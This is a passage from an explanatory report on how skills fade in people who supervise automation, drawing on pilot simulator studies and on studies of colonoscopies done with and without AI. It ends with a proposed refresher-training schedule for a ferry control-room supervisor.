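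The reviews disagree about whether people retain fixed sequences, such as a checklist, better than continuous tasks, such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained fixed sequences better, but their continuous tasks included many more thinking tasks, which may explain the difference. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but found that people retained continuous tasks better when tests combined speed and accuracy. Surprisingly, people tended to retain complex motor tasks better than simple ones. Tatel also found that people retained real tasks better than artificial laboratory ones, so a laboratory experiment may exaggerate how much skill a ferry supervisor loses.

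A change in conditions between training and testing may matter more than any of these factors. The average loss was 2.07 when the place or procedure changed, compared with 0.94 when both stayed the same. Only four results came from changed conditions, but the difference is a good reason to hold some refreshers in the real control room.

Trainers can try to slow skill loss by having trainees keep practicing after they first get the task right, which psychologists call overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to make her first error-free diagnosis, five more would be 50% overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit for retention. Arthur and colleagues found little effect in their own data, but only 30 of their results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts varied little.

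Spreading practice out is another option. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found that people who had breaks between practice sessions performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people who practised without breaks. The benefit varied with the task. For the ferry school, four afternoons over a month are probably better than two full days, though this average does not show how long the breaks should be.

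### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Supervisors who work every day keep using some of their skills, so airline pilots are a closer match for them than people who stop completely. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that follows a programmed route.

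The pilots flew the arrival both with the autopilot and by hand. They flew the approach and an abandoned landing only by hand. In one hand-flying condition they could follow a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. In the other they had only the basic instruments, and only two of the 16 pilots ever practised that way. Even so, during the arrival they did not stray from their course, height or speed significantly more often by hand than with the autopilot, and they made few errors on the approach. They had more trouble after abandoning the landing, when they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flying conditions. Casner and colleagues describe this as rustiness.

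Navigation without the computer went much worse. All the pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to work the equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven missed or misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended too low. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without such an error.

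Casner and colleagues also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns pilots of such failures.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
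| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

These pilots noticed that something was wrong, but often kept following the faulty instrument. A ferry supervisor could likewise say that the camera picture looks odd and keep using it. The seven pilots whose airlines at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that this practice covered only a few familiar failures, which would fit the evidence on predictable drills.

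About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Perhaps pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills by rehearsing them in their heads. Or weaker pilots may be more easily distracted.

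The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. They describe an older experiment that did find a decline, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' scanning and control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures, sense of position and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

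### Colonoscopies before and after AI

A more recent test involves doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. The doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after AI software was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, another review, gives the later rate as 22.1%, but the counts support 22.4%.

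The study was observational, so nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may vary with the season, and rates may have been falling already. Doctors may have reserved the software for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the rest. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they recorded, but they cannot have recorded everything.

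Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did about 34 examinations each without AI in the later period, and three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and looked less carefully when it was off.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

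| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after losing the software were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This result is compatible with a modest decline, but it is evidence against one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69.

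The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors knew the software had gone for good, while the Polish doctors still worked in centres that used it. Also, a doctor who had begun to overlook very small growths would do worse only on the Polish measure. The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses, as it had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

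A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to AI. It looked back at six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but six doctors can easily differ for reasons unrelated to their training.

Together, these studies do not establish that doctors lose the ability to find growths after working with AI. Employers should still measure how well their supervisors work without the software, both when it is briefly unavailable and after a longer period without it.

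### Whether checking habits last

The ferry supervisor may remember how to compare the camera with the list of detected objects long after she has stopped doing it. Trattner offers a simple model of how this could happen. A person starts with what she has been told about an assistant's reliability and revises it with each result she sees:

believed reliability = (weight of the statement × stated reliability + correct results) ÷ (weight of the statement + all results)

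Suppose the course tells her that the software labels 95% of objects correctly, and she gives this as much weight as 20 labels she has seen herself. After 180 correct labels, she estimates its reliability as (20 × 0.95 + 180) ÷ (20 + 180) = 0.995. She now expects one error in 200 labels instead of one in 20, and the model predicts that she will check less.

On this account, another reminder that the software makes mistakes would soon lose its effect too. Trattner instead proposes a task that nobody can complete without making the check. On the ferry, the supervisor could mark what she sees ahead on the camera image before the software's list appears. A button that says "checked" would not work, because she can press it without looking.

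Trattner has simulated the model but not tested it on people, and it concerns judging written claims, with an explanation after each one. The best evidence from simulated plants covers a week at most. People can retain some methods of checking for longer. Trattner cites studies in which people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later. But those people only had to choose answers in a test, not keep checking through hundreds of quiet crossings.

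### Comparing refreshers

Full practice exercises the most skills. In Tatel's data, occasional chances to perform a task reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, which is large compared with the average loss of 0.08. But a quick run-through may not be enough once people have lost a skill. In research by Henik and colleagues, cited by Tatel, simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had forgotten about operating a tank's gun or a missile launcher.

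A test shows whether someone needs a refresher, and it also makes her use the skill. She should take it before any practice, because people relearn quickly. By her third attempt she may do as well as ever, but in a real emergency she will have only one attempt. The test should also make her produce an answer, because Arthur and colleagues found slightly less apparent skill loss when people only had to recognise the right one.

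Mental rehearsal, or going through a task in one's head, is the cheapest refresher. Arthur and colleagues report a second meta-analysis by Driskell's group, which found that it helped with both physical and thinking tasks and improved retention more for thinking tasks. A ferry supervisor could spend five minutes before her shift working through what she would do if the radar froze in fog. She should not do this while watching live ferries, and someone has to check her answers now and then because she could be rehearsing a mistake.

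People who sometimes do the task by hand also monitor the automation better. But when they do, they must also switch off any aids that replace their own thinking. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but left the flight director on, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, steering a ferry by hand along a route drawn by software would give no practice in choosing a route. Casner and colleagues suggest that a computer-based simulator may be enough for skills such as navigation and diagnosis.

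None of these studies compared all four refreshers in people who supervise automation. Until one does, an employer has to choose a refresher based on which skill it makes the supervisor use.

### A refresher plan for the ferry supervisor

The refresher interval for each skill should depend on how fast the skill fades, how often supervisors get to use it at work, and the consequences of a mistake. US flying rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, follow similar reasoning. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months.

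The ferry school could first decide how much loss it will accept. If it allows half a standard deviation in accuracy, Tatel's line gives 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.08 × months, or about three months. This method does not work for steering by hand, which needs speed and accuracy together. For tests that combine the two, the line starts at a loss of 0.58 standard deviations, so no interval meets the limit. People are unlikely to lose that much immediately, and a straight line may fit the early weeks badly. The school has to pick a short interval and adjust it.

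The frequencies of use in this plan are invented.

| Skill | Use at work | Refresher | First interval | Evidence for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a ferry to hold position and checking that it slows | Every few weeks | Ten minutes in the simulator, including one order that fails | 3 months | Average loss of accuracy in motor skills |
| Steering by hand | Once or twice a year | Half an hour at a simulated helm, without a plotted route | 1 month | None that gives a usable figure |
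| Working out which source is wrong | A few times a year | An hour with two unfamiliar, unannounced failures | 2 months | None, but such skills had weakened in pilots after 4 months |
| Handling a fire, an evacuation or a lost link | Almost never | A three-hour drill with everyone who would take part | 6 months | None, but 2 years is probably too long |
| Noticing a rare failure | Needed every shift, seldom exercised | Ten minutes of frequent failures, away from the live controls | Every shift | Gains within a session only |
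| Comparing the camera with the list of objects | Every shift | A review of recorded checks, and a changed task if they have dropped | 1 month | None |

The upper limit for emergencies comes from a study that Tatel cites, in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. Six months is a judgement based on the harm a failed evacuation would cause. The school should also hold a refresher early when the software changes or a supervisor returns from long leave.

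A supervisor who works 200 shifts a year would spend about 52 hours in the sessions. The ten-minute sessions at the start of each shift take up 33 of those hours, and the evidence for them comes mostly from studies in which people looked for letters on a screen. A school that cannot run the whole plan could give these short sessions to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors and compare how many real and simulated failures the two groups catch.

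The other intervals can change with experience. Each diagnosis refresher should present the two unfamiliar failures before any teaching, and the school should record those scores separately from later attempts. If ten supervisors diagnose all 20 failures correctly after two months, the school might try three months with some of them. It should not go straight to six months, because 20 correct diagnoses out of 20 are still compatible with an error rate of 14%.
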